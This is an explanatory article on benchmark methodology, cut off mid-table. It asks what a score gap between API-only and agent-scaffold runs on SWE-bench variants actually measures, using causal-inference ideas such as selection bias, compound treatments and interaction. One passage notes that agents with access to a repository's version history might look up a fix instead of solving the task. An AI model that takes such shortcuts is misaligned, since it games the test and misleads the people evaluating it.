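# Agent scaffolds and API-only access in software engineering benchmarks: what a score gap between them measures

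## Testing a model by single call or as an agent

Researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of programming tasks with automatic grading, to measure how well large language models write code. An evaluator can test a model on these tasks with API-only access or as an agent. With API-only access, the model receives one prompt through its application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software calls it, and answers in one response, with no tools and no chance to run code. As an agent, the model works through software called a scaffold (many sources say "harness"), which lets it read files, run commands, get the output back and act again, often for dozens of steps, before it submits an answer. The commands run in a machine or container called the execution environment.

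Single-call and agent scores often appear side by side. The difference between them reflects more than the value of the tools, because much else changes along with the tools, as the example of a single bug shows.

### One bug in both conditions

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. A user reported that `plt.subplots(ncols=2, sharey=1)` crashed because the function accepted `True` for `sharey` but not 1, which programmers often use in its place. The maintainers fixed the bug by changing a few lines in `gridspec.py`. The report is now a task in SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") on GitHub.

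Under API-only access, someone has to choose which files to put in the prompt before the model starts. The matplotlib codebase in these tasks averages about 4,400 files and 646,000 lines, far more than the prompts could hold. Jimenez and colleagues tried two ways of choosing files. The first used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, and filled the prompt with the top-ranked files up to a limit of 13,000, 27,000 or 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The second, "oracle" retrieval, supplied exactly the files that the maintainers' own fix edited, excluding test files. BM25 is more realistic, because an engineer facing a new bug has no list of the files that the fix will edit. But at the 27,000-token limit, BM25 retrieved none of the oracle files in almost half of the tasks, so the model often had to repair code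 that was not in its prompt.

The prompt contained the issue, the chosen files, an example patch and a request for a single patch in reply. A patch is a text file that lists which lines to remove and which to add, with file names and line numbers. For the matplotlib bug, Claude 2, an Anthropic model of 2023, received the oracle files and returned a patch that changed two lines. The old code checked whether `sharex` or `sharey` was a true-or-false value, and the new code also accepted anything equal to 1 or 0. The model did nothing after returning the patch, and it never ran the command that crashed. The patch then passed all the hidden tests.

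Jimenez and colleagues tested no agents, so the agent's half of the example is a sketch and not a log, though each step in it is routine:

1. The agent receives the issue and a command line in a container that holds the repository as it stood before the fix. It searches for `sharey` and opens `gridspec.py` at the lines that come up.
2. It saves the reporter's example as a script, runs it and gets the same error.
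3. It edits the check for `sharey` and runs the script again. The error is gone.
4. It tries the same thing with `sharex`, which still crashes, and so it revises the edit to cover both arguments.
5. It runs the project's existing tests for this function, finds nothing newly broken, and submits.

The same hidden tests then determine whether the result passes. The agent never had access to the new test that the maintainers wrote for this bug, but it did have the repository's older tests, which probably included most of the hidden tests for existing behaviour. An agent can therefore run some of the hidden tests before it submits a fix, while the oracle prompt does not include the test files. Extra steps can also hurt, because an agent changes the state of its environment as it works, and Anthropic warns that its mistakes can then spread and compound.

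### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench holds 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change, and kept only the tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

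Each surviving task comes with two lists of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the maintainers' fix is applied, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix and check that the new code has not broken anything else. The matplotlib task has one fail-to-pass test and 39 pass-to-pass tests, compared with one and 51 for a median task.

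To score a patch, the evaluation software restores the repository to its state before the fix, installs it, adds the maintainers' tests and applies the patch. If the patch does not apply, the software tries to repair it by removing surplus context lines and recalculating the headers. If it still does not apply, it scores zero. Otherwise the tests run, and the task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes. A test missing from the log counts as failed. The procedure is the same whether the patch came from one response or from an hour of trial and error, which is largely why people feel free to compare the two.

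Some of the tests were unfair. In one task, a user of the library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test passes only if the repaired code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording the maintainers chose in a discussion that the model never receives. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. Working with the benchmark's creators, the company had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task, and removed any task in which at least one of them found a serious fault in the description or the fail-to-pass tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks.

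SWE-bench Verified was the standard version for about a year and a half. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full set. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. It also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the reference fixes or task descriptions word for word, which means the tasks had leaked into training data. The company stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro.

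Deng, Da and colleagues at the company Scale AI had built that version, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), to be harder and less exposed to leaks. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public ones, 276 from the private code of start-ups, and 858 that Scale AI holds back to check for overfitting later. The reference fixes average 107 changed lines across about four files. Scoring works as before, but each description also lists detailed requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names that new functions and classes must have. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and retracted the recommendation. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes other descendants of SWE-bench that cover more programming languages, issues with images, and the writing of new features.

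These faults affect any score gap between API-only access and an agent. If a task's tests reject correct work, the model will usually fail it in both conditions, which shrinks the gap in percentage points. Leaked solutions may also shrink the gap, since a model that can reproduce a fix from its training data gains little from searching for the bug.

### Resolve rate, pass@k and pass^k

The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the submitted code passes the benchmark's own tests. If a model resolves 300 of the 500 Verified tasks, its resolve rate is 60%.

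Models usually give different output when someone runs them again, so evaluators sometimes make several attempts at each task. They can then report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for work like customer service, where an agent that succeeds now and then is not much use. If a task has had n attempts and c of them succeeded, the estimates are

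pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. The evaluator averages the results over all tasks. Take three tasks with four attempts each, and k = 2:

- Task A, four successes: pass@2 = 1 and pass^2 = 1.
- Task B, two successes: pass@2 = 5/6 and pass^2 = 1/6.
- Task C, no successes: pass@2 = 0 and pass^2 = 0.

The averages are 61% for pass@2 and 39% for pass^2. The resolve rate over the same twelve attempts, which is also pass@1, is 50%. A reader therefore needs to know k and the number of runs to interpret a bare percentage. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers too often base pass@1 on a single run and too rarely give the number of runs.

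An agent may write five versions of a fix, test each one and submit the last, and this still counts as one attempt under pass@1. Five API-only responses would count as five attempts. Scoring those responses by pass@5 does not make the comparison fair, because pass@5 gives credit if any of them passes the hidden tests, while the agent had to choose one version without access to those tests.

### The parts of a scaffold

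Two studies from 2026 took scaffolds apart by reading their source code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared 13 open-source scaffolds along 12 dimensions. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, went through eleven systems, among them commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and sorted their code into seven subsystems. The two schemes overlap heavily. For a benchmark score, the parts that matter most are probably these:

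- The loop, which sends the conversation to the model, carries out the action that the model requests, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The most common form is ReAct, a plain alternation of reasoning and action, and seven of Rombaut's 13 scaffolds use it as their main structure. Others plan first, restart after a failure, or search a tree of alternatives, and 11 of the 13 combine several of these patterns.
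- The tools. Among the same 13 scaffolds, the number that the model can call runs from none to 37, but the kinds are much the same: every one of them that gives the model autonomy lets it read, search, edit and execute code.
- Context handling. A long run can outgrow the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and many scaffolds then cut or summarise the earlier steps. Mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small research scaffold, simply lets the history grow.
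- The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that go out with every call.
- The stopping rule. The run ends when the model submits, or when it reaches a cap on steps or cost.

Barbaste and colleagues also cover permissions, extensions and the coordination of sub-agents. Permissions and extensions matter more to customers than to benchmark scores, though sub-agents could well matter to both. They distinguish the agent's harness from the "evaluation harness", the software that runs an agent through the tasks and marks the results.

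Scaffolds differ enormously in size. Mini-SWE-agent has about 100 lines of code, with one loop and one tool, a command line. Claude Code has 43 tools, a permission system and support for plug-ins. Agentless is more than API-only access but hardly an agent, because it calls the model several times in a fixed order (find the faulty code, repair it, rank the candidate repairs) and the model doesn't choose the next step. "Tested as an agent" is therefore a vague description unless it comes with the model version, scaffold and settings.

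### What changes between the conditions

The table shows how a typical API-only test differs from a typical agent test on the same tasks, and how far an evaluator could remove each difference.

| What changes | API-only access | Agent | Can an evaluator hold it equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The issue and the files that someone chose | The whole repository, including existing tests; sometimes its version history and the internet | Partly. Block the history and the network, or put the files that the agent opened into the API-only prompt |
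| Feedback | None | Error messages, program output, results of existing tests | Only by taking away the agent's ability to run code |
| Number of attempts | One draft, one submission | Many drafts, one submission | Submissions, yes. Drafts, roughly: sample several API-only patches and pick one without using the hidden tests |
| Tokens | One prompt and one response | Every step, usually with the earlier steps sent again | The total, yes. How the tokens are spent, no |
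| Output format | A patch written out in full, with line numbers | Edits to files, from which the scaffold computes the patch | Yes. Let the API-only model return edited code and have a script compute the patch |
| Time limit | The time for one response | The time for many responses and for every command and test | Yes, though a limit that suits an agent will almost never affect a single call |
| Stopping rule | The response ends | The model submits or reaches a cap | No. The evaluator can only set the caps so high that they rarely matter |
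| Instructions | The task and an example patch | The task, a system prompt and descriptions of the tools | Mostly. The task can have the same wording, but tool descriptions have no API-only counterpart |

The table omits the list of tasks, the hidden tests, and the snapshot (the exact dated version of the model) because these need not change between a single call and an agent run. An evaluator can keep them the same with little effort.

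Controlling what information an agent can see is hard because its container may hold more than the repository's current files. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original SWE-bench Pro set-up left the full version history within the agent's reach, where an agent might find the answer instead of working it out. The center's version hides the history until scoring begins and blocks access to GitHub. A model with API-only access cannot look up answers this way, so a score gap measured without these protections could partly reflect answers the agent looked up.

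The difference in output format is easy to overlook. In the API-only test, a model that understands the bug can still score zero if its patch is too malformed for the evaluation software to repair. An agent that edits files directly rarely has this problem.

Giving both conditions the same feedback changes what the evaluator is comparing, because feedback is most of what distinguishes an agent from a single call. If the evaluator sends test results back to the API-only model and lets it try again, the test is no longer API-only. If the agent can read files but not run anything, the evaluator is comparing two ways of choosing which code the model reads. Either could still be a sensible experiment.

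Deng and colleagues gave every model at most 50 turns, and they also capped the cost at $2 per task in the runs they analyzed more closely. These limits can stop an agent partway through a repair it would have finished. With API-only access, an evaluator could spend the same $2 on dozens of separate responses, but would then need a rule for choosing which one to submit.

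## When a score gap shows cause and effect

People usually read a gap between API-only and agent scores as a causal claim that the tools and the execution environment raised the score by that many points. Statisticians have a standard account of what such a claim means, which goes back to *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (Rubin, 1974). *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives a simplified version that applies to benchmarks almost unchanged.

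### Two scores for every model

Write Y(m, a) for the score that model m would get on a given set of tasks under access a, where a is either "API" (API-only access) or "agent". Output varies from run to run, so Y(m, a) is best read as an average over many reruns. In this sense every model has two scores, even if nobody ever runs it both ways. The effect of agent access on model m is the difference between them:

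effect on m = Y(m, agent) − Y(m, API)

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "The effect of the scaffold" is therefore incomplete until the evaluator names the alternative, which could be a prompt with files picked by a search formula, a prompt with the oracle files, or another scaffold.

Holland also restricts causes to things that could have been different for the same unit. In this sense, a pupil's schooling can cause a test score, but the pupil's race cannot. Access counts as a possible cause because an evaluator can usually run the same model either way. It makes little sense to ask what Claude 2 would have scored if OpenAI had made it, so the vendor does not count as one.

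People often see only one of the two scores. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one, so nobody will ever know what the new course did for that child. Similarly, many published tables give one score per model, without the score the model would have got under the other kind of access.

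### What the raw gap contains

Suppose a table lists some models that ran as agents and others that ran with API-only access. Let A be the access that each model actually had, and let E[ … | A = agent] mean the average over the models that ran as agents. The raw gap is

E[Y(m, agent) | A = agent] − E[Y(m, API) | A = API]

Now subtract and add one quantity that the table does not contain, E[Y(m, API) | A = agent]. This is the average that the models run as agents would have scored by API. The raw gap becomes the sum of two terms:

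E[Y(m, agent) − Y(m, API) | A = agent]

\+ E[Y(m, API) | A = agent] − E[Y(m, API) | A = API]

The first term is the effect of access on the models that ran as agents. The second is selection bias, the amount by which the two groups' scores would have differed if every model had been run with API-only access. Holland's version of this equation assumes that the effect is the same for every unit. The equation here holds without that assumption, but its first term then covers only the models that ran as agents.

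Take four models:

| Model | Ran as | Score by API | Score as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Agent | 60 (not observed) | 70 |
| Q | Agent | 50 (not observed) | 60 |
| R | API-only | 40 | Not observed |
| S | API-only | 30 | Not observed |

The agents average 65 and the API-only models average 35, so the raw gap is 30 points. P and Q would have averaged 55 if they had been run through the API. The effect on them is therefore 65 − 55 = 10 points, and the selection bias is 55 − 35 = 20. Two thirds of the gap exists because P and Q are better models. A reader of the published table sees only the scores 70, 60, 40 and 30, and can't calculate this split from them.

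The 10 points also don't measure how much R and S would gain as agents. If they would gain only 2 points each, perhaps because weak models lose track of the task in long runs, the average effect over all four models is 6 points. If they would gain 20 each, it is 15.

Selection can also hide an effect. Gelman and Hill's textbook chapter *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable* describes two invented medical trials. In one, the treatment does nothing but appears to work because healthier patients receive it. In the other, the treatment helps every patient, but sicker patients receive it, so the two groups end up looking alike. The second case could easily arise with language models. An evaluator on a tight budget might run cheap models as agents, with dozens of calls per task, and give expensive models one call each. If the scaffold raises the cheap models' score from 40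 to 50 and the expensive models score 50 without it, the table will show no gap between the two setups.

### Why a mixed table is an observational study

In an experiment, the experimenter chooses which units get the treatment, while in an observational study this depends on other factors, which may be related to the outcome. Comparing agents with API-only models in a results table is observational, even though every score came from a controlled test with automatic grading.

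Whether a model is tested in an agent scaffold or through the API alone depends largely on vendor, price and availability. A company that sells a coding agent has a strong incentive to test its newest model inside that agent. An outside evaluator who pays by the token has to limit long runs. Models that their providers have withdrawn keep their old scores, often from a time when a single call was the normal test. All of these factors are related to how good the model is, so the selection term is unlikely to be zero.

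*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects many public cases in which a model's score changed by several points or more when its scaffold changed. But the paper calls this evidence observational, because different teams with different engineering budgets built the scaffolds, and the scaffolds differ in many ways at once.

Statistical adjustment can sometimes allow an observational study to show cause and effect. If the analyst can list every variable that influenced both the access and the score, and compares models only with others that match on those variables, the selection term disappears. Gelman and Hill call this condition ignorability, and note that nobody can prove it holds, because something unrecorded may always have influenced the choice. For models, the list would include release date, size, price and the vendor's confidence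 in the product, which is not recorded anywhere.

Adjustment also requires overlap, meaning that comparable models include some with each kind of access. If every model released this year ran as an agent, there is no recent API-only model for comparison, and a regression has to extrapolate from older ones. In a table of a few dozen models, matching on two or three variables will often leave little or no overlap.

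Such tables still have some value. Rubin concluded that researchers should randomize whenever possible, but that in many cases carefully controlled nonrandomized data are a reasonable and necessary basis for estimating causal effects. But the case for relying on such data is much weaker for benchmarks than for education or medicine, because a proper benchmark experiment is usually cheap and harms nobody.

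### Running one snapshot both ways

An evaluator who runs one model snapshot on the same tasks, first through the API alone and then in an agent scaffold, has done an experiment. The selection term is zero by construction because the evaluator chose the access and the same model is in both groups. Random assignment is unnecessary when each model gets both treatments.

This design relies on what Holland calls the scientific solution to the fundamental problem, which replaces the unobservable score with an assumption that something stays constant. In his example, people who flick a light switch and see the light come on conclude that the switch caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That conclusion requires temporal stability, meaning that the response to a treatment doesn't depend on when someone applies it, and causal transience, meaning that the first treatment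 doesn't alter the response to the second.

Both assumptions are far more plausible for a language model than for a schoolchild. A snapshot's weights do not change when someone calls it, so a model that has tried a task by API retains nothing from that attempt in the agent run, provided that the evaluator resets the container and turns off any feature that carries notes between sessions. Temporal stability needs more care, since a provider might change the serving software or default settings between the two runs. Running both conditions in the same week, in mixed order, avoids most of this problem.

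The result is an average over tasks, so it doesn't show which tasks changed. Suppose a model resolves 300 of 500 tasks by API and 350 as an agent, an effect of 10 percentage points. The agent may have resolved the same 300 tasks and 50 more, or it may have resolved 90 new tasks and failed 40 that the single call got right, for instance because it kept editing after it had found the fix. The two cases call for different advice about when to use the agent, and telling them apart requires a task-by-task comparison with some reruns.

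The experiment measures the combined causal effect of changing the tools, the feedback, the number of drafts, the token budget, the instructions and the output format together. It doesn't estimate the effect of any single change. If half of a 10-point gain came from letting a script write the patch file, for example, it would be wrong to say that tools added 10 points.

### One label, many treatments

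Epidemiologists have the same problem with treatments such as "prevention of obesity", which could mean diet, exercise or surgery. Hernán and VanderWeele call these compound treatments in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), and examine when an effect estimated with one mix of implementations can inform decisions elsewhere. "Running the model as an agent" is also a compound treatment, with at least as many implementations as there are scaffolds.

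In a companion paper, VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, work out the notation with an example from surgery. Patients may have an operation or not, and those who have it may get surgeon 1, 2 or 3. An outcome then needs two labels, one for the treatment and one for the version. For benchmarks this gives Y(m, agent, k), the score of model m as an agent in scaffold k. The single symbol Y(m, agent) is safe only if every scaffold would give the same score:

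Y(m, agent, k) = Y(m, agent, k′) for all scaffolds k and k′

Under the condition VanderWeele and Hernán call treatment variation irrelevance, a treatment can have different versions as long as the differences don't affect the outcome in question. Differences in scaffolds' terminal colours probably meet this condition, but differences in how they handle context probably don't.

One remedy is to treat each version as a separate treatment and report the effect of surgery by surgeon 2, or of running in mini-SWE-agent at a stated release with stated settings. This is usually the right approach for benchmarks. VanderWeele and Hernán describe two situations in which it fails for surgery, and both have counterparts here. In the first, the surgeon's identity is not recorded, just as some scores are published without a description of the scaffold. In the second, the patient has no say in who operates,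 so the relevant figure is the average over surgeons. A programmer whose employer will pick the coding agent next year is in that position. But an average over scaffolds depends on which ones are included and how often, so an average over a leaderboard's entries reflects the scaffolds its submitters happened to build.

Researchers disagree about how precisely an analyst must specify a treatment. Hernán advises adding detail until no vagueness that matters is left, advice that Lundberg (2019) discussed with a group of sociologists in *Versions of Treatment*. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* takes the opposite view, that the effect of obesity on mortality can be well defined even if nobody says how a person's weight would change. The dispute matters less for scaffolds, because a scaffold is software and an evaluator can usually name the exact release in a line of text.

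### When the effect depends on the model

The effect of a scaffold may be large for one model and small for another. Statisticians call this interaction: the effect of one variable depends on the level of a second. For two models and two kinds of access, it is the difference between two differences:

interaction = [Y(m₁, agent) − Y(m₁, API)] − [Y(m₂, agent) − Y(m₂, API)]

The same formula works for comparing two scaffolds instead of two kinds of access. To separate the contributions of model and scaffold, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in each of two scaffolds, with everything else constant. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per configuration, in a minimal scaffold, an improved one and a full one that checks its own steps and can roll back mistakes. From the minimal to the full scaffold, GLM-5.1 rose from 52.5%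 to 65.5% and GPT-5.4 from 55% to 63.5%. The interaction is the difference between these gains of 13 and 8.5 points, or 4.5 points. That was enough to put GLM-5.1 ahead in the full scaffold, although it had trailed in the minimal one.

The grid allows nine comparisons, and six are counted as reversals of rank. That count deserves some caution because three of the six involve a lead of half a point, which is a single attempt out of the 200 per configuration. The rise from the minimal to the full scaffold is much firmer, at least 8.5 points for every model.

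*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial interactions between models and scaffolds, in a test of 19 configurations built from ten models and two scaffolds. Its benchmark, however, measures whether an agent obeys a developer's instructions about how to do the work, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit of measurement, as VanderWeele noted in 2009 for medical risks. Suppose a scaffold raises one model's score from 50% to 75% and another's from 90% to 95%. The interaction is strong in percentage points, because the gains are 25 and 5, but there is none in relative failure rates, because the scaffold halved both models' failures. Models that already score high can gain few percentage points, so a shrinking gap on an old benchmark is weak evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering.

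Interaction between model and scaffold also limits how far the result of a matched test generalizes. If the test finds an effect of 10 points for one model snapshot in one scaffold, that effect was measured only for that pair. Subtracting 10 points from the next model's agent score to estimate its API score assumes that the interaction is close to zero.

### Three levels of matching

Many comparisons fall between a mixed table and a clean experiment. They match the models to some degree, and "the same model" can mean quite different things. It helps to separate three levels:

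| Level | What stays the same | What the match removes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | The developer and the product line | Most differences between developers, such as their general approach to training | Version, size, settings and the whole bundle |
| Snapshot | The exact dated model | All differences between models | Settings and the whole bundle |
| Snapshot with equal settings | The dated model, plus reasoning effort, sampling settings, output limit and task wording | Differences in settings that have nothing to do with agent access | The parts of the bundle that define an agent: tools, feedback, repeated drafts, the stopping rule |

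A same-family comparison removes less than it seems to. Suppose an older snapshot scores 50 by API, and a newer one from the same family scores 58 by API and 65 as an agent. Someone who has only the older API score and the newer agent score sees a gap of 15 points under a single product name. The missing score of 58 splits it:

65 − 50 = (65 − 58) + (58 − 50) = 7 + 8

The scaffold accounts for 7 points of the gap and the new version for 8, so more than half of what looks like the effect of agent access comes from the developer's progress between two releases. Developers sometimes release different versions under the same product name, so two table rows with the same label may come from different snapshots.

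Comparing different snapshots can overstate or understate the scaffold's effect. If the older snapshot had run in the scaffold and scored 57, and the newer one had scored 58 by API, the gap would have been −1. The scaffold would have seemed useless even though it added 7 points.

The split of 7 and 8 also depends on the order in which the two changes are measured. It comes from measuring the version change through the API and then the scaffold's effect on the newer snapshot. Suppose the older snapshot would have scored only 52 as an agent. In the reverse order, the scaffold adds 2 points to the older snapshot, and the new version adds 13 to the agent. Both orders total 15, but the splits differ because the changes interact, with the scaffold raising the newer snapshot's score by more. In that case there is no single share due to the scaffold, and an evaluator should say which snapshot the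 figure refers to.

Comparing runs on the same model snapshot removes any effect of model version, but the settings can still differ. Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before they answer, and an evaluator may have left the API-only run on a low default while the scaffold used the maximum. Suppose the newer snapshot scores 58 by API at the low default, 61 by API at the maximum, and 65 with the scaffold. Then 3 of the 7 points between the original two runs come from the effort setting, which a user with API-only access could have changed, and 4 come from the other differences between the runs. An evaluator who reports 7 points has calculated the gap correctly but tested a broader treatment than most readers would assume.

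Even with equal settings, an agent scaffold differs from API-only access in more than one part, so finding which part causes a score gap requires experiments that change one part at a time.

### Variables that the scaffold itself changes

Statistically adjusting for parts of a bundle after the runs can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. This can happen when an analyst compares runs that used equal numbers of tokens, to correct for agents using more, or counts only valid patches, to correct for API-only patches often being malformed.

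But access itself affects tokens and validity. Gelman and Hill advise against adjusting for any variable that the treatment may have changed, and they illustrate the danger with a hypothetical trial of child care and home visits. The programme raises every child's IQ score, by 10 points in some families and 15 in others, for an average of 13.5. It also improves the parenting in most families. When an analyst tries to estimate the effect "apart from parenting" by adding parenting quality, measured after the programme, to the regression, the estimated effect falls to −1.5 points.

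The programme harmed nobody in this example, but the adjustment compares the wrong families. Families in the programme whose parenting is still poor are the ones whose parenting it could not improve, and their children have the lowest scores. The untreated families with poor parenting include many that would have improved in the programme. Among families with good parenting, the untreated ones managed it without help and have the highest-scoring children, while the treated ones are a mixture of families like these and families that needed the programme.

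Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. With API-only access, a model writes valid patches for 60 of them, mostly the simpler ones, and 36 of those patches pass. The other 40 patches are malformed and score zero. With an agent scaffold, the model writes valid patches for all 100 tasks and resolves 40 of the 60 simpler tasks and 10 of the 40 harder ones.

| | API-only access | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved, out of all 100 tasks | 36 (36%) | 50 (50%) |
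| Resolved, out of valid patches | 36 of 60 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Resolved, out of the 60 simpler tasks | 36 (60%) | 40 (67%) |

The agent scores 14 points higher than the API-only condition across all tasks, and it also scores higher on the 60 tasks where both produced a valid patch. But if an analyst drops the malformed patches, the agent scores 10 points lower, because the filter removes the hard tasks only from the API-only results.

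Pairing runs by token count would match the agent's easy tasks with the API's hard ones and make the agent look better than it is. An agent run that ends after 20,000 tokens probably had an easy task, while a model that uses 20,000 tokens in a single response probably struggled. Adding token use to a regression and checking whether the effect of access disappears doesn't help either. Gelman and Hill explicitly reject that reasoning, because a coefficient that drops by half doesn't show that half the effect operates through the added variable.

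Variables settled before the run, such as the repository, the length of the maintainers' fix and the snapshot's release date, are safe to adjust for because no scaffold can alter them. A token limit, unlike the number of tokens used, is also set in advance. It is part of the treatment, so the scores under it are the result of a real experiment with that limit. Similarly, an evaluator can address validity by rerunning the API-only test with a script that computes the patches, which changes the format for every task, instead of discarding the tasks where the format went wrong.

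### The product as the treatment

A reasonable objection to separating model, scaffold and tool effects is that people use a whole product, such as a particular model in a particular release of Claude Code. If the evaluator pins the snapshot, the scaffold release and the settings, the product is one treatment with one version, and Y(m, agent, k) is as well defined as any quantity in a drug trial, where a tablet also combines several ingredients. Zhang and colleagues consider a strong form of this objection, that crediting a score to either the model or the scaffold is a category error. They accept it as a description of deployment, but reply that anyone who uses benchmark scores to rank models still needs to isolate the model's contribution.

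Pinning the model to one snapshot removes the ambiguity about versions. Running that snapshot both through a single API call and inside the agent product then gives a sound estimate of what a user gains by switching from the call to the product on similar tasks. That estimate may be all that is needed by a buyer, who has no reason to care whether the gain came from the search tool or the retries.

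Pinning the product does not remove selection bias. If the pinned product uses one model and the API-only score comes from another, the two still differ in the model, however exact the labels are. The API-only setup needs pinning too, because the same product will show a bigger gain over an API prompt that BM25 filled with irrelevant files than over one that held the right files.

Pinning also doesn't show which part of the product caused the score gap. If the vendor replaces the model, rewrites the system prompt or drops a tool, the buyer has a new treatment. The old estimate applies to it only to the extent that the change doesn't affect the score, which the original experiment did not test.

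## Leaderboards and tables that mix models and scaffolds

Most published evidence about scaffolds comes from leaderboards and comparison tables, which are observational and therefore open to selection bias. Comparing only rows with the same model name removes some of that bias. The remaining bias depends on who ran the tests and with what settings, and the tables often omit this information.

### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

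In one popular example, Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 resolves 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They present the 9.5-point difference as the effect of changing only the scaffold.

The 45.9% comes from Scale AI's public leaderboard for the benchmark that Deng and colleagues built. The leaderboard lists the exact snapshot, claude-opus-4-5-20251101, with a score of 45.89%, plus or minus 3.6 points. Scale ran the model in SWE-agent, an open-source research scaffold, with up to 250 turns and no cap on cost.

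The origin of the 55.4% is unclear. Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, but the page no longer includes it. The same figure appears in a chart by Quesma (2026), dated 6 April, which ranks three agents and seven bare model names in one list. Quesma describes the score as self-reported, but it doesn't match the 51.6% that the Center for AI Safety gives as Anthropic's own result.

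Other evaluators have run the same model. The center got 51.4% in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line. Joobandi (2026), in *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, describes runs by Augment Code, which makes the coding agent Auggie, on the same 731 public tasks that Scale uses. The results for Opus 4.5 are:

| Scaffold | Who ran it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale AI | 45.9% |
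| Claude Code | Augment Code | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Augment Code | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | Center for AI Safety | 51.4% |
| Anthropic's own set-up | Anthropic | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Augment Code | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Unknown | 55.4% |

In Augment Code's runs, Claude Code scored only 3.9 points above Scale's figure. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, that difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance, although a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. Augment Code has an obvious interest in the result, and its numbers are slightly inconsistent. Joobandi writes that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor, but the percentages imply about 12.

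Besides the scaffold, the 45.9% and 55.4% results may differ in the evaluator, the date, the turn limit, the budget, the time limits, and whether the agent could find the fix in the repository's later history. Reasoning effort probably differs too. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* notes that Anthropic's official result for Opus 4.5 used a "64k thinking setting", but Scale's row for Opus 4.5 doesn't mention thinking, while its row for Opus 4.6 does. None of these settings is known for the 55.4% result, so the 9.5-point gap can't be treated as a measurement of the scaffold's effect.

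Zhang and colleagues compare the 9.5-point range across scaffolds with the 4.9-point range across the six leading models in Scale's scaffold, and conclude that the scaffold range is about twice the model range. That conclusion depends on which figure is used for Claude Code. With Augment Code's figure, the scaffold range shrinks to 3.9 points, which is smaller than the model range. The top six models on a leaderboard will also tend to score close together because of how they were selected. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, goes further than Zhang and colleagues and attributes a range of 50.2% to 55.4% for Opus 4.5 to "scaffold differences alone".

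Scale's "standard" leaderboard also mixes setups. Its footnotes mark some rows as mini-SWE-agent runs, and others as runs with a capped cost and only 50 turns. Scores can also differ when the scaffold is the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 36.3% in SWE-agent on an early results page from Deng and colleagues, which included a warning that the results could change. The current leaderboard lists 41.8%, 5.5 points higher, for the same snapshot, effort level and scaffold.

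In September 2026, Scale released a second version of the benchmark with 642 validated tasks. The new leaderboard at Scale Labs names the scaffold in each row, which is an improvement. But Opus 5 scores 99.4% there in Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon scores 99.2% in mini-SWE-agent, so a better scaffold could add less than one percentage point to either score.

### Developers' own scores and open scaffolds

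In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) survey agent design and collect results on SWE-bench Verified. They find that developers report higher scores for their own models than other people get with open-source scaffolds. For Claude and Gemini models of the same generation, they put this advantage at 2 to 4 points and attribute it not to the models but to scaffold decisions, such as prompt design, choosing among candidate patches and using more compute.

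The estimate rests on two pairs. Anthropic reports 80.9% for Opus 4.5, against 77.6% in the open scaffold OpenHands. Google reports 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent. But the survey's own table contains two more Claude models that permit the same comparison:

| Model | Developer's score | Best open scaffold | Gap | Mini-SWE-agent | Gap |
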